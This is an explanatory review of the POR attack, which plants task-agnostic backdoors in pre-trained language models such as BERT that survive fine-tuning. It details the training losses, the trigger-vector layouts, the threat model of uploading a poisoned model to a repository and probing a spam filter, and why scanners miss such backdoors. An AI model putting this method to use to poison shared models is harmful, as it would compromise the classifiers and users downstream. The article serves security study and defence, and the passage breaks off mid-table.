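# "Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All": hidden triggers in language models that survive fine-tuning

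## Downloaded language models and the attacker the paper assumes

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* is a computer security paper about language models that developers download and adapt. It showed that the publisher of such a model can hide words or symbols in it that later steer the classifiers other people build from it. The publisher does not need to know what those classifiers will be used for. A spam filter, a detector of abusive posts and a program that sorts news by topic could all inherit the same hidden words from one file. Lujia Shen and Shouling Ji of Zhejiang University wrote the paper with seven co-authors from Zhejiang, Wuhan University, Huawei International in Singapore and Pennsylvania State University. It appeared at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in November 2021.

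### From a downloaded model to a working classifier

Training a language model from scratch takes a great deal of text and computing power, so most developers start with a pre-trained model, which someone else has trained on a large body of unlabelled text and published. That training gives the model a general grasp of the language. A developer downloads the model and trains it further on a smaller set of labelled examples, such as emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. This second stage is called fine-tuning, and the job it prepares the model for is called the downstream task. Fine-tuning is much smaller in scale than the first stage. The paper mainly uses BERT, a pre-trained model from Google with 110 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and in most experiments Shen and colleagues fine-tuned it on only 8,000 labelled texts.

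BERT splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It adds a special token, [CLS], before the first one and an end marker after the last. It then computes a list of 768 numbers for each token, called the token's output representation. A text of $N$ tokens yields the lists $T_0, T_1, \ldots, T_{N+1}$, where $T_0$ belongs to [CLS]. Each layer of the model mixes information between tokens, so $T_0$ can represent the whole text. To build a classifier, the developer adds a small new network, the classification head $G$, which computes a label from $T_0$ alone: $G(T_0) = \text{label}$.

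The head receives only those 768 numbers from the email, so whoever controls them controls the label. But fine-tuning usually changes all of a language model's weights, including the downloaded ones. Anything hidden by an attacker who publishes the model therefore has to survive training that the attacker neither runs nor sees.

### Backdoors that need to know their target

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, phrase or symbol in text, or a small pattern in an image. On all other inputs, the model works as it should. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the attack for neural networks in *BadNets*. They added a trigger to some of the training images, changed the labels of those images to the one they wanted, and trained the network as usual. On handwritten digits, the network's error on clean images rose by at most 0.17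 percentage points. For traffic signs, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues also tried to pass a backdoor on to a second task, with less success. After they retrained a backdoored network for American signs to recognise Swedish ones, it classified 74.9% of clean images correctly and 61.6% of images with the trigger. The trigger caused extra mistakes, but the attacker could not choose which. Even this effect depended on a setting that favoured the attacker, since they retrained only the last layers and left the earlier ones unchanged.

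In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) found a way to choose the label in advance. Their example is a face-recognition model with a hidden rule that identifies anyone with a certain tattoo as Elon Musk. The published model does not have Musk among its labels, so no test of its labels can reveal the rule. The rule has no effect until a company, say Tesla, adapts the model to its own staff and adds Musk as a label. The attacker ties the trigger to the internal features that pictures of Musk produce, at a layer that the user will probably leave frozen. Publishers customarily recommend which layers to freeze, so the attacker can influence this choice. The method fails if the downstream task never includes the target person. It also fails fairly easily if the user trains more layers, and users of language models normally train all of them. Of the four defences that Yao and colleagues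 tried, training more layers was the only one that worked, though it could reduce accuracy somewhat.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, took on that procedure directly. Write $L_P$ for the attacker's loss, which is low when texts with a trigger receive the attacker's label, and $L_{FT}$ for the loss that the user minimises in fine-tuning. One fine-tuning step of size $\eta$ changes the attacker's loss by approximately

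$$-\eta \, \nabla L_P \cdot \nabla L_{FT}.$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, their product is negative, and the user's ordinary training raises the attacker's loss and weakens the backdoor. Their method, RIPPLES, penalises this conflict while the attacker prepares the weights. It also starts the trigger words close to words that typically go with the target label. When the attacker had the user's dataset, the model classified all negative film reviews containing a trigger as positive, while its accuracy on clean reviews was 92.3%, against 92.9% for a model without a backdoor. The attack was less effective on spam, where the triggers got 57.8% of spam emails past the filter. The researchers thought this was probably because spam has such strong signs of being spam.

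The formula also shows that the attacker needs the user's data or a substitute for it, because $L_{FT}$ is the user's loss on that data. On the sentiment task, film reviews from another site, and even Amazon product reviews, gave the same 100%. On the spam task, using a different email collection reduced the filter's F1 on clean emails (a score that combines missed spam and false alarms) from 99.0 to 68.8, a drop that a user would notice.

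Shen and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they call it "impractical" to assume that the attacker knows something about the later task, since many common tasks have public datasets, as Kurita and colleagues point out. Their stronger objection is that someone who publishes a general-purpose language model cannot know which labels its users will have. A trigger tied to the label "positive review" is useless against a classifier with the labels "sport" and "business", and the published model has no labels or head yet. Shen and colleagues therefore make the trigger produce a fixed output representation, whatever label the future head assigns to it. This backdoor is task-agnostic, meaning that the attacker can plant it without knowing the downstream task.

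Shen and colleagues believed they were the first to do this for language models. That claim needs qualifying, because *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, which Zhengyan Zhang, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues posted in January 2021, describes an attack that also forces texts with triggers onto predefined output vectors. Shen and colleagues compare their own attack with it. A third task-agnostic attack, *BadPre*, followed in October 2021.

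### What the attacker can do, and what has to go right

The paper illustrates its threat model (its assumptions about the attacker) with a spam filter. An attacker uploads a backdoored model to a public repository such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download models. A cloud provider downloads the model, fine-tunes it on a spam dataset and offers the filter to email services such as Gmail or Outlook. The attacker tries the triggers on the finished filter, finds one that makes it output "not spam", and adds that trigger to real spam.

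The attacker controls all the weights of the published model and can plant several triggers at once, but can't change the architecture because users might notice. The attacker has no control over anything after publication, including the task, the labels, the training data, the fine-tuning settings and the head's random initial weights. Because those initial weights are random, even an attacker who guessed the task correctly would not know in advance which label a given trigger will produce.

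Anyone can publish a model, but developers have no obvious reason to take a stranger's copy of BERT when they can get it from Google. Shen and colleagues reply that an attacker can offer something the big publishers do not, such as a model with the newest architecture or one for a specialised field (they mention BioBERT, which its makers trained on biomedical text). Kurita and colleagues add that an attacker could set up a false mirror of a well-known model. Some old evidence suggests that users were careless about checking what they downloaded. In 2017 Gu and colleagues looked through the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pre-trained image models, and found 22 entries with no checksum, the short code that lets a user confirm that a file has arrived unaltered. One well-liked model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned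 the mismatch. None of these three papers measured how often developers adopt a model from an unknown publisher, and the size of the threat probably depends more on that number than on the mathematics of the attack.

The user must also fine-tune the model into a classifier. Gmail is a bit odd as an example of such a user, since Google made BERT and has little need for someone else's version. A small company without the means to train its own model is a more believable victim. The premise also leaves out people who download a model to write text and never add a classification head. The experiments cover classification and the recognition of names in text, and the paper leaves text generation and translation to later work, so the results do not show what happens to those users.

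The paper assumes that the filter will look normal when the user tests it before deployment. This is the easiest premise to accept, because developers usually measure clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary inputs), and a test set without triggers cannot show what a trigger does. A careful user could also run tools that search a model for backdoors, but the premise concerns most users, who don't usually test for more than accuracy.

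The attack depends on access to the finished service more than the paper acknowledges. Without that access, the attacker has a set of triggers but does not know what any of them does. (The attacker in *BadPre* also queries the downstream model.) The assumption is reasonable for a public spam filter, because the attacker can open an account, send it some emails and see which ones reach the inbox. The attacker could not run this test on a classifier that a bank uses for its internal documents, although with only two labels a blind guess would be right about half the time. A service can also limit the number of queries or watch for strange ones. And the attacker must first find out which services use the backdoored model, which the paper does not explain how to do.

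### What a model repository checks

Shen and colleagues tested the first premise on Hugging Face. They uploaded their backdoored models, clearly labelled as such to protect users, and found that they could publish them freely and anyone could download them. They write that the company "has confirmed that this is a serious threat". They name no employee and quote no message in that passage, so their account is the only evidence of the confirmation. The upload is easy to believe, because the *Red Alarm* team had put a backdoored model on the same site, and Shen and colleagues used it in their comparison. Neither upload shows that anyone would have used an unlabelled model from an unknown account.

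The Hub, Hugging Face's site for downloading models, held around 2.1 million models in January 2026. According to the company's *Malware Scanning* page, a malware scanner checks every file in a repository each time the owner changes the repository. The main worry is a file format called pickle, long the default for models made with the software library PyTorch. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and those instructions can run any program on the computer that loads the file. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page, a scanner reads the instructions without running them, lists the outside functions they call, and highlights suspicious ones. The company warns that this method is not foolproof.

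Other firms have since added their own scanners. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the security company Protect AI describes a tool that catches pickle exploits and similar exploits in other formats, and a companion page covers a JFrog scanner that analyses any code it finds in a model file. Cisco has extended ClamAV, a free antivirus program, to detect dangerous loading instructions in common model formats. Since October 2025, the Hub has also displayed results from VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects findings from many scanners.

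These tools address a real problem. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and on ClawHub, a repository of add-ons for AI agents. The entries steal passwords, hijack agents to mine cryptocurrency and "open backdoors". Here "backdoor" has its older meaning of a way into someone's computer, not a trigger in a language model.

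Such scanners would not detect the kind of backdoor that Shen and colleagues built, because the file has the same architecture as a clean BERT and needs no extra code. Only the values of its weights differ, and no single value is suspicious, since every fine-tuned copy of BERT has slightly different ones. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* calls such backdoors "nearly impossible to spot through conventional scanning". Trend Micro sells security products and has a reason to stress the danger, but the point follows from what the scanners examine. Safer file formats do not help either. Hugging Face promotes safetensors as a secure alternative to pickle, but a backdoored model in that format would load without running any hostile program and still respond to its triggers. VirusTotal lists hidden backdoors among the risks to the AI supply chain, but the tools it describes look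 for harmful code and unsafe loading.

Gu and colleagues recommended in 2017 that repositories require digital signatures, and the Hub lets publishers sign their changes with a cryptographic key. Hugging Face says that a signature guarantees where a file comes from, but not that the file is safe. A signature exposes a false mirror if the user checks whose key it is, and it exposes tampering by anyone who lacks the publisher's key. It does little against the attacker in this paper, who is the publisher and can validly sign the backdoored model. An honest publisher may also sign a backdoored model unknowingly, after adapting one that somebody else made. Kurita and colleagues noted the same limit for checksums, which are only as trustworthy as the source that issues them, and concluded that independent auditors would need ways to find a backdoor in the model itself.

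## Tying a trigger to an output representation instead of a label

This backdoor links a trigger to a fixed list of numbers, so an auditor would have to find that link. Shen and colleagues call the list a predefined output representation, or POR, and other researchers also call the whole attack POR. In a BERT classifier, the POR is a list $V$ of 768 numbers, the same length as the output representation of [CLS]. The attacker chooses $V$ before planting the backdoor.

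Write $F(x)$ for the [CLS] representation that the model computes from a text $x$, and $I(x, \alpha, t)$ for the same text after someone has inserted the phrase $\alpha$ at $t$ random places. The phrase is a trigger for $V$ if, for any text $x$,

$$F(I(x, \alpha, t)) = V.$$

The label is then $G(V)$, which does not depend on $x$. A negative film review and a positive one that both contain the trigger give the head the same input, so they get the same label. This holds for any task, because the head has to assign some label to $V$.

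Shen and colleagues illustrate this with a book-review classifier. For a sentence praising *Harry Potter*, the [CLS] representation starts with −0.89 and −0.37 and ends with 0.88, and the label is "positive". Replacing *Harry Potter* with the trigger, *Don Quixote*, changes every value in the representation to 1.00 and the label to "negative".

Training can get close to satisfying the equation, but not exactly. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Patronus*, compared representations by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. In a backdoored BERT, texts with a trigger had a similarity of 0.99 to one another, against 0.69 for texts without one. In a clean BERT, the triggers made little difference (0.65 against 0.64).

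Fine-tuning then moves these outputs. Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *LMSanitator*, write that the output stays approximately equal to $V$ if the user's training does not remove the backdoor, whereas Zhao and colleagues think the shift is large enough to defeat defences that record the POR in advance. The attack can still work after quite a lot of movement, because it only needs the head to give the same label to all texts containing a given trigger, even if their outputs are some way from $V$. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *UOR*, plotted the outputs of a closely related attack and found that they still formed tight clusters after fine-tuning on film reviews. But the output for a trigger on its own sometimes landed in a different region from the output for a text containing it, so the surrounding words can still affect the output.

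The attacker still has to guess which output the head will use. Most BERT classifiers use [CLS], but some models average the representations of all tokens, and name-finding programs label each token separately. Shen and colleagues therefore define the POR for any set of tokens. In one experiment, they planted two triggers in the same model, one for [CLS] and one for the average.

### Two losses and a frozen copy

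The attacker starts with two copies of a clean BERT. One is the reference model, whose weights stay frozen, and the other is the target model, which will carry the backdoor. The training text comes from Wikipedia and needs no labels.

For an ordinary text of $N$ tokens, let $T_i$ be the target model's representation of token $i$ and $T_i'$ the reference model's. The loss is

$$L_{\text{clean}} = \sum_{i=0}^{N+1} \text{MSE}(T_i, T_i'),$$

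where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared differences between two lists. It is zero at the start, when the copies are identical, and grows only if the target model drifts away from its original behaviour. For a text that contains a trigger, the loss is

$$L_{\text{trigger}} = \text{MSE}(T_0, V) + \sum_{i=1}^{N+1} \text{MSE}(T_i, T_i').$$

The first term pulls the [CLS] representation towards the POR. The sum keeps every other token where the reference model puts it.

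Shen and colleagues warn that without the clean loss, the model would produce $V$ for every text, since that would be enough to make the other loss small. Any classifier built on such a model would give every text the same label, and the user would notice at once. To make both losses small, the model has to produce $V$ when a trigger is present and its usual output otherwise. After training, the attacker discards the reference model and publishes the target model.

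Neither formula contains the user's loss $L_{FT}$, so unlike an attacker using RIPPLES, this attacker needs no data for the user's task. For the same reason, the training does not specifically protect the backdoor from fine-tuning, so only experiments can show whether it survives.

### Why one trigger is not enough

The attacker fixes $V$ but not $G(V)$, which depends on the user's training and can change from one run to the next. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* fine-tuned one backdoored BERT with five random seeds, and the label that a given trigger produced changed with the seed.

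How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if a trigger maps to any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs a trigger that maps to a particular one. For a spammer facing a filter with two labels, the aims coincide because the only wrong label for spam is "not spam", and the attack fails if every trigger maps to "spam". With nine topics, it is easy to cause some mistake but much harder to cause a specific one. Shen and colleagues therefore plant several triggers in one model, each with its own POR, and try to spread the PORs so that they reach as many labels as possible.

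For two triggers and two labels, "Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All" gives the first trigger the POR $V$ and the second $-V$. Suppose the head is linear, with weights $w$ and bias $b$, and a positive score means "spam". Then $V$ gets the score $w \cdot V + b$, and $-V$ gets the score $-w \cdot V + b$. These scores have opposite signs exactly when $|w \cdot V| > |b|$.

Suppose a head reads four numbers instead of 768, with weights (0.5, −0.2, 0.3, 0.1) and a bias of 0.1. The POR (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, which gives "spam", and its negative scores −0.7 + 0.1 = −0.6, which gives "not spam". The attacker can therefore reach both labels. If the bias is 0.9, the scores are 1.6 and 0.2, and both triggers give "spam". The POR (−1, 1, −1, −1) would have given "not spam", with a score of −1.1 + 0.9 = −0.2. But the attacker chooses the PORs before the head exists and can't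 calculate which one will work, so the best plan is to try a varied set.

Real heads are more complicated than this one. *BadPre* describes the usual head as two fully connected layers, and if there is a nonlinear step between them, reversing every input may not even approximately reverse the score. Fine-tuning can also change the two outputs so that they are no longer exact opposites.

Shen and colleagues propose two ways of spreading the PORs, both built from blocks of 1s and −1s:

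- **POR-1** divides the 768 numbers into eight blocks of 96 and uses nine triggers. The first trigger has −1 in every block. Each later trigger changes one more block to 1, until the ninth has 1 everywhere.
- **POR-2** divides them into three blocks of 256 and uses every combination of signs. Three blocks with two possible values each give $2^3 = 8$ triggers.

The eight combinations in POR-2 correspond to the corners of a cube, with one dimension for each block. Shen and colleagues' conference slides show POR-2 at all eight corners and a simplified POR-1 as a path through four of them, from all −1 to all 1.

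The reasoning behind both POR-1 and POR-2 is informal. Shen and colleagues conjectured that the gradual change in POR-1 would stop all the PORs from falling on the boundary between labels. They based POR-2 on the belief that the labels occupy evenly distributed regions of the output space. POR-2 makes better use of the argument about opposites, because its eight PORs form four opposite pairs, while in POR-1 only the first and last are exact opposites. POR-2 also reached more labels in their tests.

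Neither arrangement guarantees that every label has a trigger. Du and colleagues argue that PORs chosen by hand can miss labels. In their results on a two-label task with abusive tweets, all three POR triggers worked perfectly but led to the same label. Their own attack learns the representations during training and pushes the clusters for different triggers apart.

### Where in the model the backdoor sits

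BERT's embedding layer looks up a starting list of numbers for each token, and the twelve layers of its encoder combine those lists into the output representations. The backdoor could be in either part. RIPPLES, for instance, relied partly on replacing the embeddings of its trigger words.

Shen and colleagues swapped the embedding layers of a clean BERT and a backdoored BERT. They ran 200 clean texts and 200 texts with triggers through the two hybrids and the two original models, and compared the outputs by cosine similarity.

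| Hybrid model | Compared with | Clean texts | Texts with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean embeddings, backdoored encoder | Backdoored model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clean embeddings, backdoored encoder | Clean model | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Backdoored embeddings, clean encoder | Backdoored model | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| Backdoored embeddings, clean encoder | Clean model | 0.97 | 0.97 |

All the models agree on clean texts, but on texts with a trigger, each hybrid behaves like the model that supplied its encoder. The backdoored encoder produces the POR even with clean embeddings, while the backdoored embeddings have no noticeable effect without that encoder. This is good causal evidence because Shen and colleagues changed one part of the model and checked whether the effect remained. However, they tested only one backdoored model this way, and the experiment doesn't show which of the encoder's twelve layers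 matter.

They then examined attention, the mechanism by which each layer moves information between tokens. An attention weight sets how much one token's new representation draws on another token. The classifier correctly labelled "I love the movie" as positive, but inserting the trigger "uw" changed the label. BERT splits "uw" into two tokens, "u" and "##w". In the backdoored model, [CLS] gave high attention to "u" from the seventh layer to the twelfth, while in the clean model it gave very little to either token.

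[CLS] attended little to "##w" in the backdoored model too, but inserting "u" alone did not produce the POR, however many times the researchers repeated it. The maps show "u" attending to "##w" in the first three layers, so they concluded that the trigger's tokens first combine and that [CLS] then reads the result from one of them. They call the token that [CLS] reads the star, the tokens that support it planets, and tokens that make no difference comets. In a sentence containing "Don Quixote", the four tokens of the name had unusually similar representations in the second-to-last layer, and were also closer to the representation of [CLS] than in the clean model.

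Shen and colleagues conclude from this that manipulated attention is the leading factor behind the attack's success, but the maps do not support so strong a claim. Each map describes a single sentence, and although the appendix adds more maps, the paper does not report an average over a large set of texts. Also, attention is the only way for information to pass between tokens in a transformer such as BERT, so if a trigger changes the [CLS] representation, attention must have carried information from the trigger to [CLS], directly or through other tokens. High attention to the trigger is therefore expected in almost any backdoor of this type. It doesn't explain how later calculations turn that information into $V$, and the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time could be just as important.

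The test with "u" alone is stronger evidence because it shows that the trigger needs both tokens. The paper does not report a similar test of attention, which would involve blocking [CLS] from attending to the trigger in particular layers and checking whether the POR still appeared.

Other work is inconsistent about which layers hold the backdoor. In *BadPre*, attention in the clean and backdoored models looks similar for the first ten layers and differs only in the last two, but the published map shows only one attention head, and that attack trains the model in a different way. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* reports that resetting a layer near BERT's output greatly weakened its backdoor for some labels, and infers that the backdoor sits mainly in the top layers. But when Du and colleagues reset the top layers of a model with their own backdoor, the attack still worked. One possible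 reason they give, which seems plausible to me, is that a reset can change which label a trigger produces while leaving the link between trigger and output intact in the layers below.

### NeuBA, BadPre and the claims to be first

*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* describes a neuron-level backdoor attack (NeuBA) that works on nearly the same principle as POR. Wei and colleagues note that both attacks measure the distance to the fixed vector by mean squared error.

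The two differ in how they keep the model normal. NeuBA continues the model's original training task on clean text while it plants the backdoor, so its total loss is $L_{BD} + L_{PT}$, the backdoor loss plus the ordinary pre-training loss. For BERT, that task is mainly to predict words hidden from a sentence. POR instead copies the outputs of the frozen reference model. This makes it easier to apply to other models, because pre-training tasks vary and the attacker need not reproduce them. (Du and colleagues give this reason for using a clean reference model in their own attack.)

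NeuBA also uses different vectors, with every pair orthogonal ($V \cdot V' = 0$). This keeps them well apart but doesn't give the reversal that POR gets from opposite vectors, so the attacker can't infer one vector's score from another's. The NeuBA researchers tested their attack on both image and text models, while Shen and colleagues tested only text models.

*BadPre* uses no fixed vector at all. Its attacker takes the hidden-word task and, in sentences that contain a trigger, replaces the correct answers with random words. The loss is

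$$L = \sum_{\text{clean}} L_{MLM} + a \sum_{\text{trigger}} L_{MLM},$$

where $L_{MLM}$ is the usual loss for predicting hidden words and $a$ sets the weight of the corrupted examples. The model learns to produce bad representations when it meets a trigger, and a classifier built on it then makes mistakes. This is an untargeted attack, and nothing in the loss steers a trigger towards one consistent label. Du and colleagues go so far as to say that it differs from a backdoor attack, since its main purpose is to disrupt the model. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) treats it more like NeuBA, with an attacker who searches the planted triggers for one that always produces the desired label. Both descriptions can hold, because a damaged representation may happen to fall consistently on one side of a two-label classifier, but BadPre does not train for this.

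All three papers claim to be the first of their kind. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* calls NeuBA the first attack to poison pre-trained weights for later fine-tuning without knowledge of the user's task. It acknowledges earlier attacks on models that users leave unchanged, and a 2018 attack that made inputs with a trigger resemble reference examples from the user's data. Shouling Ji and Ting Wang, who worked on the 2018 attack, also co-wrote the POR paper, which claims the first backdoor in pre-trained language models that needs no task-specific labels. *BadPre* claims "the first task-agnostic backdoor attack" on such models, and kept the claim when it appeared at ICLR in 2022. Its main text cites neither of the other two papers and names RIPPLES as the most closely related work.

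NeuBA has the best claim to being first by date of publication. It was online nine months before BadPre and ten before the POR paper, and it also appeared at an ICML workshop in 2021. Shen and colleagues knew of NeuBA, since they reproduced it for their experiments, so their claim to be first is hard to defend as worded. The dates cannot show who had the idea first or whether the teams worked independently. POR extended the published method with the frozen reference copy, the arrangements of opposing vectors, and tests on a wider range of language models.

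## How well the backdoor survives fine-tuning

The backdoor can survive to different degrees. After fine-tuning, one copy of a trigger may be enough to change a label, or it may take six. A trigger may also work every time but produce only a label that the attacker has no use for.

### Counting insertions

The attack success rate comes from image classification, where the trigger is usually one patch in one picture. Shen and colleagues argue that it suits text badly, because a trigger word can appear any number of times. They count the copies because the rate depends on how many the tester inserts. One copy in a long email may give a rate of 0%, while many copies in a short text may give 100%.

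The effectiveness $E$ of a trigger $\alpha$ on a text $x$ is the smallest number of insertions that gives the text the trigger's own label:

$$E = \min \{\, t : G(F(I(x, \alpha, t))) = G(F(\alpha)) \,\}.$$

They compute it only for texts that do not have that label already. Stealthiness is the share of the text that those copies take up,

$$S = \frac{E \cdot l_\alpha}{l_x},$$

with both lengths in characters. Despite the names, low values are better for the attacker.

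Suppose a classifier labels a 200-character review "positive" and the trigger "uw" on its own "negative". The review's label changes to negative only after two insertions of "uw". Then $E = 2$ and $S = 2 \cdot 2 / 200 = 0.02$, or 2% of the text. In the paper's test on Amazon reviews, "uw" was more effective than in this example, averaging 1.07 insertions and 1% of the text.

Both measures have gaps. An average of two could mean two copies in every text, or one copy in most texts and ten in a few. The definition gives no value for a text whose label never changes. The share of characters is only a rough guide to what a reader would notice, since a stray "uw" looks odd however short it is. A trigger on its own can give a different output from a text containing it, so Du and colleagues insert the trigger into validation texts and take the most common result as its label.

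### Few insertions on most tasks, more on spam

Shen and colleagues used 12 datasets for classifying reviews, detecting abusive posts and spam, and sorting texts into four or nine categories. From each dataset, they usually drew 2,000 texts to measure clean accuracy and 1,000 to test the triggers, in addition to the 8,000 for fine-tuning.

"Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All" first tested five backdoored models with nine triggers each. Each model used a different kind of trigger, such as rare words, book titles or emoticons. The triggers needed an average of 1.90 to 3.08 insertions to work on Amazon reviews, depending on the model, and 1.39 to 2.83 on tweets. Clean accuracy stayed close to an ordinary BERT's. Individual triggers were less predictable than these averages suggest. For example, "oqc" needed 3.09 insertions on Amazon but 1.00 on Twitter.

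"Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All" compares its attack with RIPPLES, an earlier attack that ties triggers to a label, using five models trained by each method, with one trigger per model. The table gives the average number of insertions for each dataset, ordered from shortest to longest average text length.

| Dataset | Task | POR | RIPPLES |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Film reviews | 1.00 | 1.00 |
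| Twitter | Abusive posts | 1.14 | 6.27 |
| OffensEval | Abusive posts | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| Amazon | Product reviews | 1.30 | 2.35 |
| Jigsaw | Abusive posts | 1.54 | 2.33 |
| Yelp | Business reviews | 1.29 | 3.27 |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1.53 | 4.03 |
| Enron | Spam | 5.02 | 9.30 |
| Ling-Spam | Spam | 6.17 | 8.85 |

"Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All" prepares the RIPPLES models on SST-2, where the two methods tie. The other rows therefore show how RIPPLES performs on data that its attacker did not plan for. That is a fair test of the paper's scenario, where the attacker doesn't know the task, but it gives little evidence about how RIPPLES would perform if the attacker guessed the task well.

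Spam filtering, the paper's own example of a victim, was the hardest of these tasks to attack. Text length is only part of the reason, since Enron emails are about a tenth longer on average than IMDB reviews but needed more than three times as many insertions. The strong signs of spam that Kurita and colleagues blamed for their weak results may matter here too. Six copies of a two-letter trigger took up less than 1% of a Ling-Spam email, but on Enron the average share was 4.8%, and for one trigger it was 16%. The averages also mix triggers that lead to "spam" with triggers that lead to "not spam", and only the second kind helps a spammer.

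Shen and colleagues used six triggers to compare their attack with NeuBA, a similar attack published earlier the same year. They measured effectiveness by the number of trigger insertions needed, which averaged 2.12 for their own model, with an attack success rate of 78.3%. The model that the NeuBA team had published on Hugging Face needed 5.81 insertions and had a success rate of 31.0%. Two reproductions of NeuBA did no better than 7.02 insertions and 36.1%.

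POR does better on average, but not with every trigger. One trigger in the published NeuBA model had a success rate of 98.7%, compared with 59.8% for the POR version, although it needed 4.38 insertions and the POR version needed 2.63. Position probably explains this difference between the measures, since the researchers put the trigger at the start of the text to measure the success rate and at random places to count the insertions needed. An attacker can choose the position and may need only one good trigger, so the gap between the two attacks is probably smaller in practice than the averages suggest. Later tests still support ranking POR above NeuBA. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on IMDB reviews, NeuBA had a success rate of 11.2%, barely above the 9.3% of a clean model, while POR-1 had 99.5%.

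The backdoor also survived in classifiers that do not rely on [CLS]. With a head that reads the average of all tokens, both triggers needed fewer than two insertions. Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned a backdoored BERT to recognize names in text, using the CoNLL 2003 dataset. Inserting triggers lowered accuracy on tokens that belong to names from 98.47% to 0% with one trigger and 0.05% with the other, as the model mostly labelled names as ordinary words. Accuracy over all tokens fell from 99.71% to 73.13%, which understates the effect because it includes words that are not names.

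"Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All" repeats the Amazon test on five other model families, with two triggers in each. XLNet, BART and ALBERT needed between 1.00 and 1.99 trigger insertions on average. RoBERTa and DeBERTa were somewhat more resistant, needing 1.62 to 3.13. Clean accuracy was between 93.5% and 95.9%.

### Which labels the triggers reach

Shen and colleagues measured label coverage, the share of a task's labels that at least one trigger produces, to judge how likely a targeted attack was to succeed. They averaged it over ten rounds of planting the backdoor and fine-tuning.

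On AG News, which has four topic labels, the nine POR-1 triggers covered 75% of the labels and the eight POR-2 triggers covered 95%. On Subjects, which also has four labels, coverage was 77.5% and 90%. On YouTube, which has nine labels, coverage fell to 45.6% (about four labels) for POR-1 and 67.8% (about six) for POR-2. Roughly doubling the number of triggers raised YouTube coverage to 58% and 82%. If every label is equally easy to reach, an attacker who needs one particular YouTube label would fail about one time in three with eight POR-2 triggers.

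Du and colleagues found much poorer label coverage. They report an average over triggers, which measures how consistently each trigger produces its label, and an average over labels, which takes the best trigger for each label and counts zero for a label that has none. On Yelp reviews with five star ratings, POR-1 scored 99.6% by trigger and 20.0% by label, because all six triggers worked almost perfectly but led to the same rating. On SST-2, which has two labels, three POR-1 triggers scored 83.6% and 50.0%, again because they all shared a label. An attacker who wants a particular label there has an even chance that none of the triggers produces it.

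These results are not directly comparable with the 2021 figures. Du and colleagues count a label as covered only if a trigger sends at least 90% of texts to it, whereas the 2021 paper counts it if any trigger maps to it. They also planted fewer triggers on most tasks, using three for tasks with two labels and six for AG News and Yelp. POR-2 needs a power of two to use every combination of signs, so their sets of three, six and 15 triggers were incomplete. They were also promoting a rival attack, so they had little reason to get the best results from POR. However, too few triggers cannot be the whole explanation, because on DBpedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, 15 triggers covered only three categories by their standard.

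### More passes and more data

Shen and colleagues tested two ways a user might unknowingly train the backdoor away. Both tests used Amazon reviews and a model with nine triggers that had worked well in earlier experiments, a choice that favours the attacker.

In the first test, they fine-tuned for 25 epochs, meaning 25 passes through the same data. Most triggers needed more insertions after the early epochs and then levelled off, with no severe loss. In the second, they doubled the number of reviews step by step from 1,000 to 512,000. Most triggers changed little at first. From about 128,000 reviews they weakened, some of them badly, and at 512,000 the attack no longer worked. (Wei and colleagues read the same experiment as showing a significant drop beyond 32,000.)

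Twenty-five passes through the usual 8,000 texts amount to 200,000 examples, more than the 128,000 at which fresh data began to damage the backdoor, so the number of training steps can't be what matters most. The researchers' explanation is that a model stops changing once it has learned a small dataset, while new examples keep changing its weights.

Fine-tuning also seems to weaken some triggers much faster than others. When the researchers used ordinary words as triggers, "the" still needed only 1.72 insertions on average after fine-tuning on 8,000 reviews that contained it about 40,000 times. "Great" needed 8.40 and "bad" needed 14.8. The researchers suggest that training on sentiment mainly changes how the model handles words that express sentiment, though "disappointed" needed only 2.58. The result for "the" is puzzling because an average review already contains five copies and the classifier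 still worked normally. The researchers say that the trigger takes effect only above a certain number of copies, but that number must often vary by more than two between reviews, so some unaltered reviews should set it off too.

"Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All" counted the classification datasets on Hugging Face to show that few users would have enough data to remove the backdoor. About three-quarters of the 221 datasets had fewer than 100,000 examples. The argument depends on the threshold found on Amazon reviews holding for other tasks, and later results suggest that it does not.

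Du et al. and Zhao et al. both fine-tuned backdoored BERT models on full datasets for three epochs. The table shows the average attack success rate with no defence. Du et al. (the 2023 columns) planted three triggers for the two-label tasks (the first three rows), six for AG News and Yelp, and 15 for Yahoo and DBpedia. Zhao et al. (the 2025 columns) used six for every task.

| Task | Training examples | POR-1, 2023 | POR-2, 2023 | POR-1, 2025 | POR-2, 2025 |
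|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Spam | 2,603 | 53.6% | 74.8% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Enron spam | 24,944 | 48.8% | 78.5% | 58.6% | 35.4% |
| SST-2 | 60,614 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| AG News | 108,000 | 95.3% | 98.5% | 78.0% | 91.4% |
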